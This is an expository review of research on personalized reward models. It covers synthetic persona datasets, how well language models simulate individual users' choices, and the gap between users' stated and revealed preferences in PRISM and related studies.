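Two answers sampled from the same model are usually too similar to give an invented user a real choice. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar in meaning ten answers to the same question were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Answers from a small Llama model averaged 0.94, even at a setting that encourages variety. The researchers then had the model list different viewpoints on the question and write one answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching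 videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. Writing answers this way lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

Next, a language model reads the persona, the question and two answers, and picks the answer the persona would prefer. Its pick can depend on which answer comes first, so Singh and colleagues present each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the pick changes.

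A persona's description often doesn't determine which response she would prefer. If it omits diet, for example, the model may choose vegan cake for her in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases, Singh and colleagues have GPT-4o choose at random and add a sentence to the description that would justify the choice. They then relabel all of that persona's pairs using the longer description. After this step, the average entropy of the simulated choices fell from 0.64 nats, equivalent to about a 66/34 split, to 0.13 nats, or about a 97/3 split.

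This makes the labels consistent, but training on such personas could teach a reward model that a description determines almost every choice, which isn't true of the two lines Ines might write about herself.

Finally, the developer has to hold back some personas for testing. If the same personas appear in training and testing, a model can do well by memorizing each one. Tang and colleagues split their personas into five groups and trained five times, each time testing on the group they had left out. Castricato and colleagues instead divided each persona's pairs between training and testing, with half of the test pairs on new questions. Their test therefore doesn't measure how well a reward model handles new descriptions, which it must do for unseen users.

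### The main datasets

The table compares these three datasets with *PLURAL*, which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built from an international survey. The row for Singh and colleagues covers their largest set, on everyday questions.

| Dataset | People described | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | What decides the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | 1,586 invented US residents | 317,200 (100 for training and 100 for testing per persona) | GPT-4 | It is the one rewritten for the persona |
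| Tang and colleagues | 50 famous people | 10,000 (100 and 100 per person) | Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's guess at the person's choice |
| Singh and colleagues | 1,500 invented people | About 420,000 | Several models | A language model's choice as the persona |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries | About 500,000 | GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | The respondent's survey answers |

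Agarwal and colleagues describe generating five pairs per respondent for each of 41 groups of survey questions. That would give 410,000 pairs in all, somewhat fewer than their rounded total.

### An answer that always wins

PERSONA is the oldest of the four. Castricato and colleagues started with anonymized records of individual respondents to a US census survey, so that combinations of age, income and occupation would be realistic. GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The researchers added personality traits at the rates found in published research, and values and quirks from their own list. GPT-4 filled in the rest.

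The questions come from PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts, of which the researchers kept the 3,868 that were proper questions and that GPT-4 labeled controversial. They matched personas with questions at random. If each group had received the questions it asks most often, a model could have learned to link a topic with one group's opinion.

GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to reflect the persona's values. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona, it preferred that answer in 96% of cases.

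In this design, the generic answer always loses, so a reward model could learn to recognize a tailored answer without checking whom it was tailored to. Pairing an answer written for Ines with one written for Rui would remove this shortcut, much as Lee and colleagues did with system messages. Tang and colleagues raise the related objection that telling the answering model about the persona may influence its answer too strongly, and that a developer collecting preferences from new users wouldn't have that information.

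### Fifty people who disagree

Tang and colleagues wanted pairs of responses on which people would make opposite choices. With GPT-4's help, they listed 11 axes of disagreement, such as politics and diet. For each axis, GPT-4 named up to five positions and a famous person who holds each one. The people are real, but their questions and choices are simulated. Half of each person's questions are tailored to that person, and the other half are the same for everyone on the axis.

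For each question, Zephyr generated 50 answers after reasoning about how users' preferences might differ. The researchers grouped these by meaning and kept four that an ordinary reward model rated about equally, so that no answer would be preferred for its general quality. GPT-4 then picked the one the famous person would prefer in three rounds of paired comparisons. On shared questions, one person's favourite can be another's rejected answer, so a model has to use information about the person.

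The filter for general quality didn't remove every common preference. Tang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten people, and these models also became better at predicting other people's choices on individual questions, but not on shared questions. A single model trained on all the choices, without knowing who made them, showed the same pattern. The shared questions are therefore the better test of personalization.

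The model needed a good description to do well on the shared questions for people outside the training data. Descriptions that GPT-4 inferred from a few choices worked better than those written by the smaller Zephyr. Descriptions that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name worked better still, but nobody could produce those for an ordinary user. When the researchers left out one whole axis at a time, politics and family were harder to predict. This suggests that learning about one kind of disagreement doesn't always help with another.

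### Survey answers in place of imagined values

Agarwal and colleagues took people's values from the Integrated Values Survey rather than asking a language model to imagine them. In the survey, 156,658 people in 92 countries answered the same questions. Agarwal and colleagues kept only questions about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, and chose 100 respondents per country to match its mix of sex, age and education.

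For each respondent and group of questions, a language model invents realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's survey answers and one that conflicts with them. Someone who puts family above country might ask whether to refuse military service to look after elderly parents. A second step expands both replies to the length of a normal chatbot response. The survey already determines which reply the respondent would prefer, so no model has to guess. The language model can still misread a survey answer or invent a situation in which the respondent would make an exception.

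The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% followed from the respondent's survey answers. The generated data contained occasional mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the original survey answers and 78.0% when given the generated data. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the conversion preserved much of the difference between countries. The variation within each country also changed little.

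The most informative experiment compares this method with ungrounded personas from PersonaHub, a large synthetic collection in which about 1,300 personas mention India. Agarwal and colleagues turned these 1,300 into preference pairs with the same two generation steps, then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,000 of those pairs and another on 5,000 pairs from Indian survey respondents.

Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated the answers from 1 to 7 on each of nine cultural dimensions. The target was India's profile in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers in 62 societies.

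| Training data for India | Average distance from India's profile | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 pairs from PersonaHub | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey respondents | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All pairs from Indian respondents | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, the survey answers reduced the distance to the national average more than twice as much as the PersonaHub data did. The language models' guesses about what the PersonaHub characters valued evidently didn't provide the same information. But the comparison covers only one country, and measuring closeness to a national average puts PersonaHub at a disadvantage because it isn't a representative sample of Indians. The experiment also doesn't test whether survey data better predicts one person's choices.

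### How well a language model chooses for someone else

The case for training reward models on the preferences of invented people holds only if a language model can choose as the described person would, the personas differ in the ways real people do, and what the reward model learns from them carries over to real people.

Castricato and colleagues tested the first claim by showing 20 personas to 80 people, each of whom answered ten questions as one persona would. They compared the majority choice for each persona with the language models' choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement was 50%, GPT-4 matched the majority on 80% to 90% of choices. Tang and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's choices for the famous people.

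In both checks, though, people were guessing what someone else would prefer. The checks show that humans and language models draw similar conclusions from the same information, but both could be wrong about the person. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) by Dong, Hu and Collier, as showing that GPT-4 judges about as well as a human third party but is less reliable as a stand-in for the person.

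Results from real users are much lower. In PRISM experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Nam and colleagues, o3 and GPT-4o predicted participants' choices from descriptions only about 60% to 75% of the time. PRISM's choices are noisy and its participants' histories are short, so these figures understate what a model could do with a full and accurate description. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that 80% or 90% agreement between guessers means similar accuracy about the person.

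How much the errors matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose Ines prefers the short answer 95% of the time, and the simulator reports the wrong choice at random in 22% of cases. It then records the short answer 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.22 ≈ 75% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a score gap of about 1.1 instead of 2.94. It would underestimate how strongly she prefers the short answer, but it would still rank the answers correctly.

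Systematic errors are worse because more simulated data reinforces them. If the simulator gives every persona who looks after a relative a preference for long, comforting replies, the reward model will learn that carers in general prefer them. Simulators are especially likely to generalise like this when a persona consists mainly of demographic facts, since these explain little of how real people differ in most subjective judgements.

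### Whether personas differ as people do

Matching the census makes a set of personas representative in age, sex and occupation, but not in taste. In PERSONA, the tastes come mostly from the researchers' list and from GPT-4. PERSONA covers only US residents, and Castricato and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may imitate Americans well because they are so heavily represented in its training data. They found some evidence that GPT-4 wasn't crudely caricaturing the personas, since no single attribute dominated its choices when they added one attribute to personas that had three others.

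The personas in *FSPO* show how variety can be thinner than it looks. Singh and colleagues generated 30 for each combination of age, location and gender. Among the few they print in full, an Asian journalist, a Swiss financial analyst and an African activist all care about sustainability. The journalist is also interested in Feng Shui, and another Asian woman, an artist, in traditional medicine. A handful of examples can't establish how common either problem is, but they illustrate two different ones. Personas can resemble one another too closely, and they can resemble stereotypes of their group. (A system can also stereotype a real user while serving her, which would be harmful even if its training data were sound.)

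Singh and colleagues argue that their random choices counteract stereotypes, because a persona can get a preference that GPT-4o wouldn't have predicted from her age or country. This should add variety, provided that GPT-4o chooses at random when told to. But real preferences are also correlated. Someone who wants the answer first may well dislike long introductions, and independent random choices wouldn't reproduce that link.

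The survey respondents in *PLURAL* have real combinations of values, which is a strong reason to prefer this approach, but training can lose much of that variety. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts an answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, but the trained models were only 0.089 points apart, or 18% of the real difference. Two passes of training on only the preferred answers kept 30%. The models did move towards their own countries' profiles. A separate reward model might preserve more of the difference, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test one.

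All these datasets also cover preferences about content more than preferences about style. *PLURAL* contrasts opposing positions on a dilemma, and Tang and colleagues note that their method for producing varied answers left style mostly unchanged. For everyday questions, Singh and colleagues used plain paragraphs throughout and told the judging model to ignore length, though their smaller dataset on film and book reviews does vary length. A reward model trained mainly on such pairs might learn what Ines's views on independence imply for an answer, but it would have few examples from which to learn why she prefers four sentences to a page.

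### From personas to real people

*FSPO* most directly tests whether training on personas helps real users. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions, rather than a reward model. Each training example contains several choices by one persona and a new question, and the model learns to assign a higher probability to the answer that persona prefers. Training on many personas should teach it to adapt to a new person from a few choices. One version first writes a description of the user from those choices, then uses the description to answer.

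Like other models trained directly on preferences, the model has an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the input, including the user's past choices, π(y | x) is the probability of answer y after training, π₀(y | x) is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. But the study with real people tested the answers that the model wrote, not these scores.

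Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific. Participants first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, then compared a personalized answer with an unpersonalized one on 11 new questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalized answer 68.2% of the time when the unpersonalized one came from the original Llama model, and 72.3% when it came from a version trained to imitate answers in the dataset. The researchers matched the answers in length, format and number of suggestions.

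These participants judged for themselves, so the result is good evidence that training on invented people can produce answers that real people like better. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from personalization. In the simulated test, a model trained on the same preferences with no information about the user beat the original Llama model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the standard personalized version. The human study didn't include the model without user information, so some of the 68.2% could reflect qualities that most people like. Showing participants answers personalized for someone else would have separated the two effects.

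The study also covered only recommendation-style questions, because Singh and colleagues chose not to personalize on values. They also report a separate test in which their method predicted 82.8% of held-out PRISM choices, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. They don't specify whether the training data for that test was synthetic or came from PRISM, so the result can't count as evidence of transfer.

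Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They trained an assistant that offers help without being asked. It learned general patterns from simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 personas, then adapted to each user from simple feedback. In a user study, 34 participants preferred its responses more often than those of less personalized versions, and their satisfaction and trust rose over several sessions. Because the assistant also adapted to real feedback, it is hard to isolate what the personas contributed. It too is an assistant rather than a reward model.

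Agarwal and colleagues asked 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. Participants chose the answer from the model trained on *PLURAL* over the untrained model's answer with probability 0.66. Another 72 people, in India and Brazil, compared the *PLURAL* model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences. They chose the *PLURAL* model's answer with probability 0.57, which was not significantly different from an even split. The synthetic data thus did about as well as real preferences, with between a third and just over half as many training pairs.

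However, the answer that is typical of a country may not be the one a particular person there prefers. One Japanese participant said that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also asked participants which answer matched their own values, which is closer to what a personalized reward model has to predict. They didn't analyse those responses because the sample was too small to represent a country.

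### When the same model writes, chooses and judges

In PERSONA, GPT-4 completes the personas, writes both answers, and plays the persona to confirm which answer is better. Its 96% agreement mostly shows that it interprets a persona the same way twice. If GPT-4 associates retired engineers with numbered lists, it will write a list for an engineer persona, choose the list when playing him, and rate highly any new model that writes him lists, all without input from a real retired engineer.

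The size of the problem can be calculated. Let a be the share of simulated choices that a reward model predicts correctly, and q the share of the real person's choices that the simulator gets right on the same pairs. With two answers per question, the reward model agrees with the person if it copies a correct simulated choice or departs from a wrong one. When a + q is at least 1, its accuracy for the real person must therefore lie between

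a + q − 1 and 1 − |a − q|.

If a model agrees with the simulator on 90% of choices (a = 0.90) and the simulator agrees with the person on 65% (q = 0.65), the model's true accuracy is between 55% and 75%. A model that matched the simulator on every choice would agree with the person on exactly 65%. Once a exceeds q, further gains on the simulated test may come from copying the simulator's mistakes.

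The automatic results in *FSPO* have this weakness because the same procedure labeled the training data and judged the final answers. The version that writes a description first won 90.3% of comparisons with the original model, nearly matching the 90.9% for a model given the true persona. Singh and colleagues conclude that the method effectively recovers the persona. In the example they print, the true persona is a travel blogger who enjoys dark humour and spontaneous adventures. The inferred description portrays a thoughtful nature lover who values community over technology, and it mentions neither the blog nor the humour. This is only one example, but it shows that two descriptions can lead to similar scores from a judge even when they describe noticeably different people.

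GPT-4 both labeled Tang and colleagues' data and wrote some of the best descriptions. They argue that this gives the trained model no shortcut. They are right that the test answers don't leak into the descriptions, which come from each invented person's separate training questions. But GPT-4 may be better at describing the pattern in its own choices than the pattern in a real person's, so its descriptions could be less useful outside the simulation.

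Using a different model as the judge provides only a limited check. Castricato and colleagues found substantial agreement between language models playing the same persona, but this could reflect shared misconceptions as easily as accuracy. GPT-5 Mini helped write *PLURAL* and also rated the trained models. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one of these was a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also helped write the data. The comparison with GLOBE is less circular because the target scores come from real managers who answered a different questionnaire, although a language model still decides where each answer falls on the scale.

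Only choices that people make for themselves avoid this problem completely. *FSPO*'s human study used such choices to test a model that writes answers. A reward model trained on personas could be tested in a similar way with PRISM, whose participants both described themselves and rated answers. The test would measure how accurately the model predicts each participant's ratings when given that participant's own description, another participant's, or none. If another participant's description worked equally well, the model would have learned from its personas what people generally like, but nothing about how to use a description.

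## What people say they want and what they choose

Tomás, another invented user, has written "Keep answers brief" in his assistant's settings, but when he compares two answers, he usually scores the longer one higher. A reward model that followed his instruction would prefer shorter answers than one fitted to his scores. PRISM's surveys and ratings let researchers study such mismatches in real people.

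### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists learn about preferences in two ways. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) defines the revealed preference approach as observing what people choose in real life, and the stated preference approach as asking what they would choose in a hypothetical situation. The obvious weakness of asking is that people often don't do what they said they would, a point the paper takes from the economist Kenneth Train.

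A different weakness of inferring preferences from choices is that it requires assumptions. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), Alice watches Bob choose between pairs of options and tries to work out what he prefers, which she can't do without limiting the kinds of preference he might have. In the classical approach of Afriat (1967), Mas-Colell (1978) and Varian (1982), she looks for a preference that explains every observed choice exactly. The Bradley–Terry model allows for Bob sometimes picking the option he likes less.

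Research on chatbots uses the terms "stated" and "revealed" preferences loosely. PRISM's stated preferences are importance ratings and short texts, with no hypothetical choices. Its revealed preferences are scores on a slider. Participants give up nothing when they set a score, so an economist might count the scores as another kind of statement. The scores are still closer to behaviour than the survey responses are, because participants are reacting to a particular chatbot answer.

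Chen and colleagues review several reasons psychologists have to expect people's statements and judgements to differ. In Hammond's lens model (1955), people infer qualities they can't observe directly, such as informativeness, from cues, which might include the length of a chatbot's answer. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) found that the weights people say they give to different pieces of information only partly match the weights researchers estimate from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain a judgement with a plausible theory of what should have influenced it. Slovic (1995) argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, in which case a survey and a rating task may produce different ones.

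A description can therefore be faithful to a user's stated preferences, his revealed preferences, or both. It is faithful to his stated preferences if he would endorse it as an account of what he wants, which one can check by asking him. It is faithful to his revealed preferences if the weights it implies match those that best explain his ratings, which one can check by predicting his future choices. Tomás's instruction, "Keep answers brief", is faithful to his stated preferences but not his revealed ones, because it implies a negative weight on length while his scores imply a positive one.

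### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants rated in the first turns of their conversations. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so neither a generous rater nor a hard question could distort the results.

The researchers used seven of the eight importance ratings from the survey, leaving out personalization because participants didn't rate it again after each conversation. Many people put most of the sliders near 100, so to find out which qualities mattered more to each person, the researchers subtracted the person's average from each rating and divided by their standard deviation. If Tomás's seven ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, his 95 for helpfulness becomes +1.5 and his 70 for creativity becomes −1. Thirty-three participants gave all seven qualities the same rating, so they had no relative priorities.

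The researchers then computed 12 features from the text of each answer. They designed seven to stand for the qualities in the survey. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases. The other five cover things the survey didn't ask about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or reminders that the writer is an AI.

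Length had the strongest association with ratings. With the other features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points on the 100-point scale. The corresponding figures were 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 for lists and headings, −2.1 for refusals and disclaimers, and almost zero for cautionary phrases. The five features the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven meant to match the survey.

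### Three ways to measure a quality

If stated priorities guide ratings, someone who puts factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each quality depend on the person's priority:

weight = β + γ × relative priority.

Here β is the weight for someone with an average priority, and γ is the change in that weight when the priority rises by one standard deviation. If γ were zero, stated priorities would not help predict ratings.

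The result depended on how each quality was measured. The table gives the average γ over the seven qualities, first with all three measures in one model and then with each measure alone.

| Measure of the quality | How Chen and colleagues built it | Average γ, together | Average γ, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature | One feature chosen in advance for each quality | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Weighted text features | All 12 features, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions of the quality | 0.33 | 0.42 |
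| Other people's perceptions | How highly other participants rated the model that wrote the answer on that quality | 0.85 | 0.93 |

People who prioritized factuality gave relatively higher scores to models that other participants found factual, but not to answers with more numbers and names. This is probably because most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. The count of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was, though longer answers did seem more factual to them. Averaging many people's perceptions of a model avoids having to guess which words make an answer seem factual.

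The effect is modest. A γ of 0.85 adds less than a point to the weight, while the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. The effect was largest for helpfulness (1.50) and for being well written (1.43), and indistinguishable from zero for creativity (0.31) and for matching the participant's values (0.17). The result for values is unsurprising, since a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect the participant's. But participants' importance ratings varied most for values, so the measure fails on the attribute where a description might have been most useful.

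### Requests about length

The survey had no slider for brevity, but some participants mentioned it in their feedback after a conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for explicit requests and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, while 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones. An independent coder confirmed about three quarters of these requests and estimated that the search had missed about four fifths of all such requests, many of them indirect.

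Requests for shorter or longer answers were associated with ratings. For each participant, the researchers took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. As this net share rose from 0 to 1, the weight on length fell by 6.2 points. The association held when they counted only requests from earlier conversations, with a drop of 3.5 points. Participants' relative priorities for the seven qualities didn't detectably predict the weight on length.

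The size of the effect matters for Tomás. The average weight on length was about 5.6 points, so someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations would have a weight of roughly 2.5 (5.6 − 3.1). They would still reward length, but less than other people do. Only someone who asked for brevity in nearly every conversation would be close to indifferent. These estimates extrapolate linearly well beyond most of the data, but they suggest that it is ordinary to want shorter answers and still rate longer ones higher.

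Requests were also unrelated to how much participants had rewarded length in the same conversation. Some participants may have been reacting to later turns, and people are more likely to ask for detail when every answer they were offered was short.

### Predicting choices the model hadn't seen

To test whether such associations improve predictions, Chen and colleagues built a simple pooled model that used the text features, which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. It ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly on held-out conversations. They then added different kinds of personal information.

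| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and similar feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Liking for particular models, from other conversations | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Participant's text on how an AI should behave | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Importance ratings, with other people's perceptions | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
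| Participant's self-description | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
| Importance ratings, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographic facts and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Better pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, or one more correct pair in about 770. With 12 comparisons and no correction for the number of tests, even that gain might be due to chance. Replacing the linear pooled model with one that could represent more complicated patterns, but still had no information about the user, helped over eight times as much.

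A statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from differences between one person's conversations found that people do differ consistently in how much they value several features, most of all length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations per person are too few to identify which participants these are. When the researchers estimated each person's length weight from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02.

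The figures for the two texts are weak evidence about descriptions, because the model only measured how similar each answer's embedding was to the text's. This method can detect that an answer and a self-description share a subject, but it misses most of what a reward model would need from an instruction. For example, making an answer brief doesn't make its embedding more similar to that of "Keep answers brief".

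### Four explanations for the gap

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and ratings, and more than one may be true.

**Limited self-insight.** People may not know what drives their ratings. This does not fully explain the weak link between what people say they want and how they rate answers, because the link grew stronger when the qualities were measured by other people's perceptions, and requests about length also tracked ratings. Insight may still be partial. Participants' reasons for choosing an answer closely followed how they perceived it but barely followed its measurable features. For example, someone who rewards length may sincerely report that the answer was informative. A full test would need reliable estimates of how much weight each person gives each quality, which PRISM's short histories can't provide.

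One possible explanation is poor measurement, as the text features may not capture what people mean by words such as "factual". The three averages rise in the order this explanation predicts, from 0.00 to 0.33 to 0.85. The difference between the first and last is statistically clear, but the differences between adjacent averages are not.

Other people's perceptions may do better only because averaging over many raters reduces noise, or because some models are better at everything. Participants' views of the 21 models were highly correlated across the seven qualities. But with this general quality removed, the average γ was still 0.29, and it fell to −0.06 when priorities were matched with the wrong qualities, so general quality can't explain the whole result. Noise could still explain part of it, since the weighted text features predicted individual perceptions poorly.

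A person's preferences can change with the request, so one written statement may not cover them. The weight on response length was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. It also varied as much between one person's conversations as between people.

The evidence for poor measurement is the strongest of the four, but the comparison of measures was exploratory. The researchers had planned in advance only the test with text features and a secondary check with other people's perceptions. The test with text features found no clear link.

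### A judge model that reads the texts

Zhang and colleagues ran a test that did use the meaning of PRISM's texts. Before building P-GenRM, their reward model that writes rubrics, they gave OpenAI's o3 different information about each participant and asked it to judge which answer the participant preferred. They used 15% of the PRISM data and averaged the results over five runs.

| What o3 had about the participant | Accuracy (%) |
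|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4 |
| Self-description | 63.2 |
| Demographic facts | 63.3 |
| Ratings of how much each quality mattered | 63.6 |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0 |
| System string (instructions to the AI) | 64.2 |
| Persona, system string and ratings together | 66.2 |

Every text helped, and three sources together added 3.8 points. These results look very different from those of Chen and colleagues, who found that the same self-descriptions added nothing and the system strings added 0.06 points.

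Some of the difference may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error for this test. If their sample contained 1,000 pairs and a text changed o3's verdict on 200 of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 1.4 points. The gains of 0.8 points from the self-description and 1.8 from the system string could then both be due to chance, while a gain of 3.8 probably couldn't. Averaging five runs reduces the randomness in o3's output but not the variation due to which pairs were sampled. The choice of pairs clearly matters. With no personal information, o3 was right only 56.3% of the time on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, which is 6 points lower than on this test and a bigger difference than the gain from all the texts together.

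The two studies also started from different baselines. The pooled model had learned what participants generally like from thousands of PRISM ratings, whereas o3 had no training on them. Zhang and colleagues quote a system string that asks the AI to be "kind and respectful" and to stick to facts. Nearly everyone wants that, so it might help o3 judge answers for any participant, but a trained pooled model would learn little from it. The test didn't try substituting another participant's text, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from information specific to the individual.

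The combined result is also ambiguous because Zhang and colleagues call the ratings "choice attributes". PRISM uses that name for the reasons participants gave after a conversation, not for the importance ratings in the survey. If o3 received reasons from the conversation it was judging, part of the 66.2% would come from information that no reward model could have in advance.

These results are consistent with each other. A capable language model can get some information from these texts, particularly if it knows little about the population, while an embedding comparison gets almost none. It is less clear whether the texts would improve a reward model already trained on many people's choices, and the available evidence is discouraging. On PersonalRewardBench's PRISM data, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.3% after training, and 62.8% when it also had personas and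 examples from SynthesizeMe. With 70 billion parameters, the figures were 63.4% and 63.7%. Those descriptions came from past choices rather than from the participants themselves, but the model from Nam and colleagues that used participants' own importance ratings also did no better than a pooled model on unseen users.

### More choices from each person

Researchers can estimate personal taste better when each person makes many choices. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their habits and tastes, including how often and why they read, which genres they like, and how much they value qualities such as an original style or rich characters. Each reader then made 100 choices between two passages of about 150 words. The passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, Reddit stories and text written by language models.

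The researchers trained a separate small reward model for each reader. When trained on 90 of a reader's choices, the model predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and with only 15 it reached around 70%. They also trained a single model on all the readers' choices and survey answers. The answers contained some relevant information, but this model wasn't necessarily more accurate than one trained on only one reader's choices.

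The survey had much the same disadvantage as the text features in PRISM. It asked about plots and characters, but a 150-word passage has little room for either. A question such as "Do you like long sentences?" might have predicted more. The passages also differed far more in style than PRISM's short answers do, which may be why 15 choices were enough to learn something about a reader.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to risk, also found that participants conveyed their preferences to an AI better, on average, through choices than through a statement. As few as two well-selected choices could be as informative as a statement. Risk is a favourable case for learning from choices, because the standard economic model that the study used for comparison describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number. Preferences about chatbot answers have many more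 dimensions, and nobody knows which two comparisons would reveal them.

### PRISM participants two years later

A description could also become unfaithful because the user changes. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, and 530 took part. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Each participant saw the system string they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed it still reflected what they wanted. Just under half edited it, mostly with small changes. People may agree too readily with their own words, but the result suggests that such texts are faithful to stated preferences and go out of date slowly.

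Participants then talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Two were copies that the researchers had fine-tuned on PRISM choices, one on everyone's pooled choices and the other with an added learned vector for each participant. The fourth was an untuned Llama model whose prompt described the participant, using either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's survey and conversations.

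| Model | Chosen as best first answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a vector for each participant | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0 |
| Llama with written information about the participant | 17.7 |

Adding written information made the answers less popular. Much of this was due to length, since the model with written information gave the shortest first answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Kirk and colleagues also note that they used small models and didn't optimize the prompts, so a leading model would probably use the same information better. Individual training helped only slightly. After the full conversations, participants rated the model with personal vectors 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's choices.

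These models write answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a reward model could use the same texts. In a second part of the study, which is closer to that task, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and system string, showed it the participant's four conversations, and asked it to rank them as the participant would. It identified the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The study had no comparison without the texts, so it isn't clear how much they helped. GPT-4o also had a strong bias towards whichever conversation came first, ranking it best in 33.8% of trials, compared with 24.1% for humans.

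Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation of 0.57 means that, ignoring ties, the methods put about 79% of pairs in the same order. Given this inconsistency, a reward model can't be expected to predict every choice. A model that perfectly predicted people's settled preferences could still score somewhat above 79%, because the ratings and rankings both contain errors. If each independently matched those preferences on 88% of pairs, they would match each other on 79%.

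"Revealed preference" also depends on how it is measured. Ratings and the amount participants said they would pay agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. Behaviour during the conversation, such as which model the participant wrote to first, agreed with these explicit measures only about 30% to 39% of the time.

### Which preference a reward model should follow

Tests on held-out choices can't show whether a reward model should follow Tomás's written instruction or his choices, because they treat his choices as the right answer. If he picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a reward model that always followed his instruction would be 30% accurate for him, even if he were happier with the assistant it trained. His ratings are the right target for a model meant only to predict his next rating, but when the model will train his assistant, predicting his ratings well isn't a good enough reason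 to overrule what he wrote.

There is a good case for following the ratings anyway. Tomás wrote his instruction with no answer in front of him, and "brief" has no fixed length. Despite PRISM's 50-word limit, the median answer was 57 words long. Someone who prefers a 70-word answer to a 30-word one may still think he likes brevity, and he would be right. Or he may object to padding and call it length. Tomás's ratings show what he meant, at least within the range of answers he saw. They also reflect preferences he has never put into words, and the psychological research gives good reason to doubt his account of why he likes an answer. If the instruction and hundreds of ratings disagree, the instruction is more likely to be wrong.

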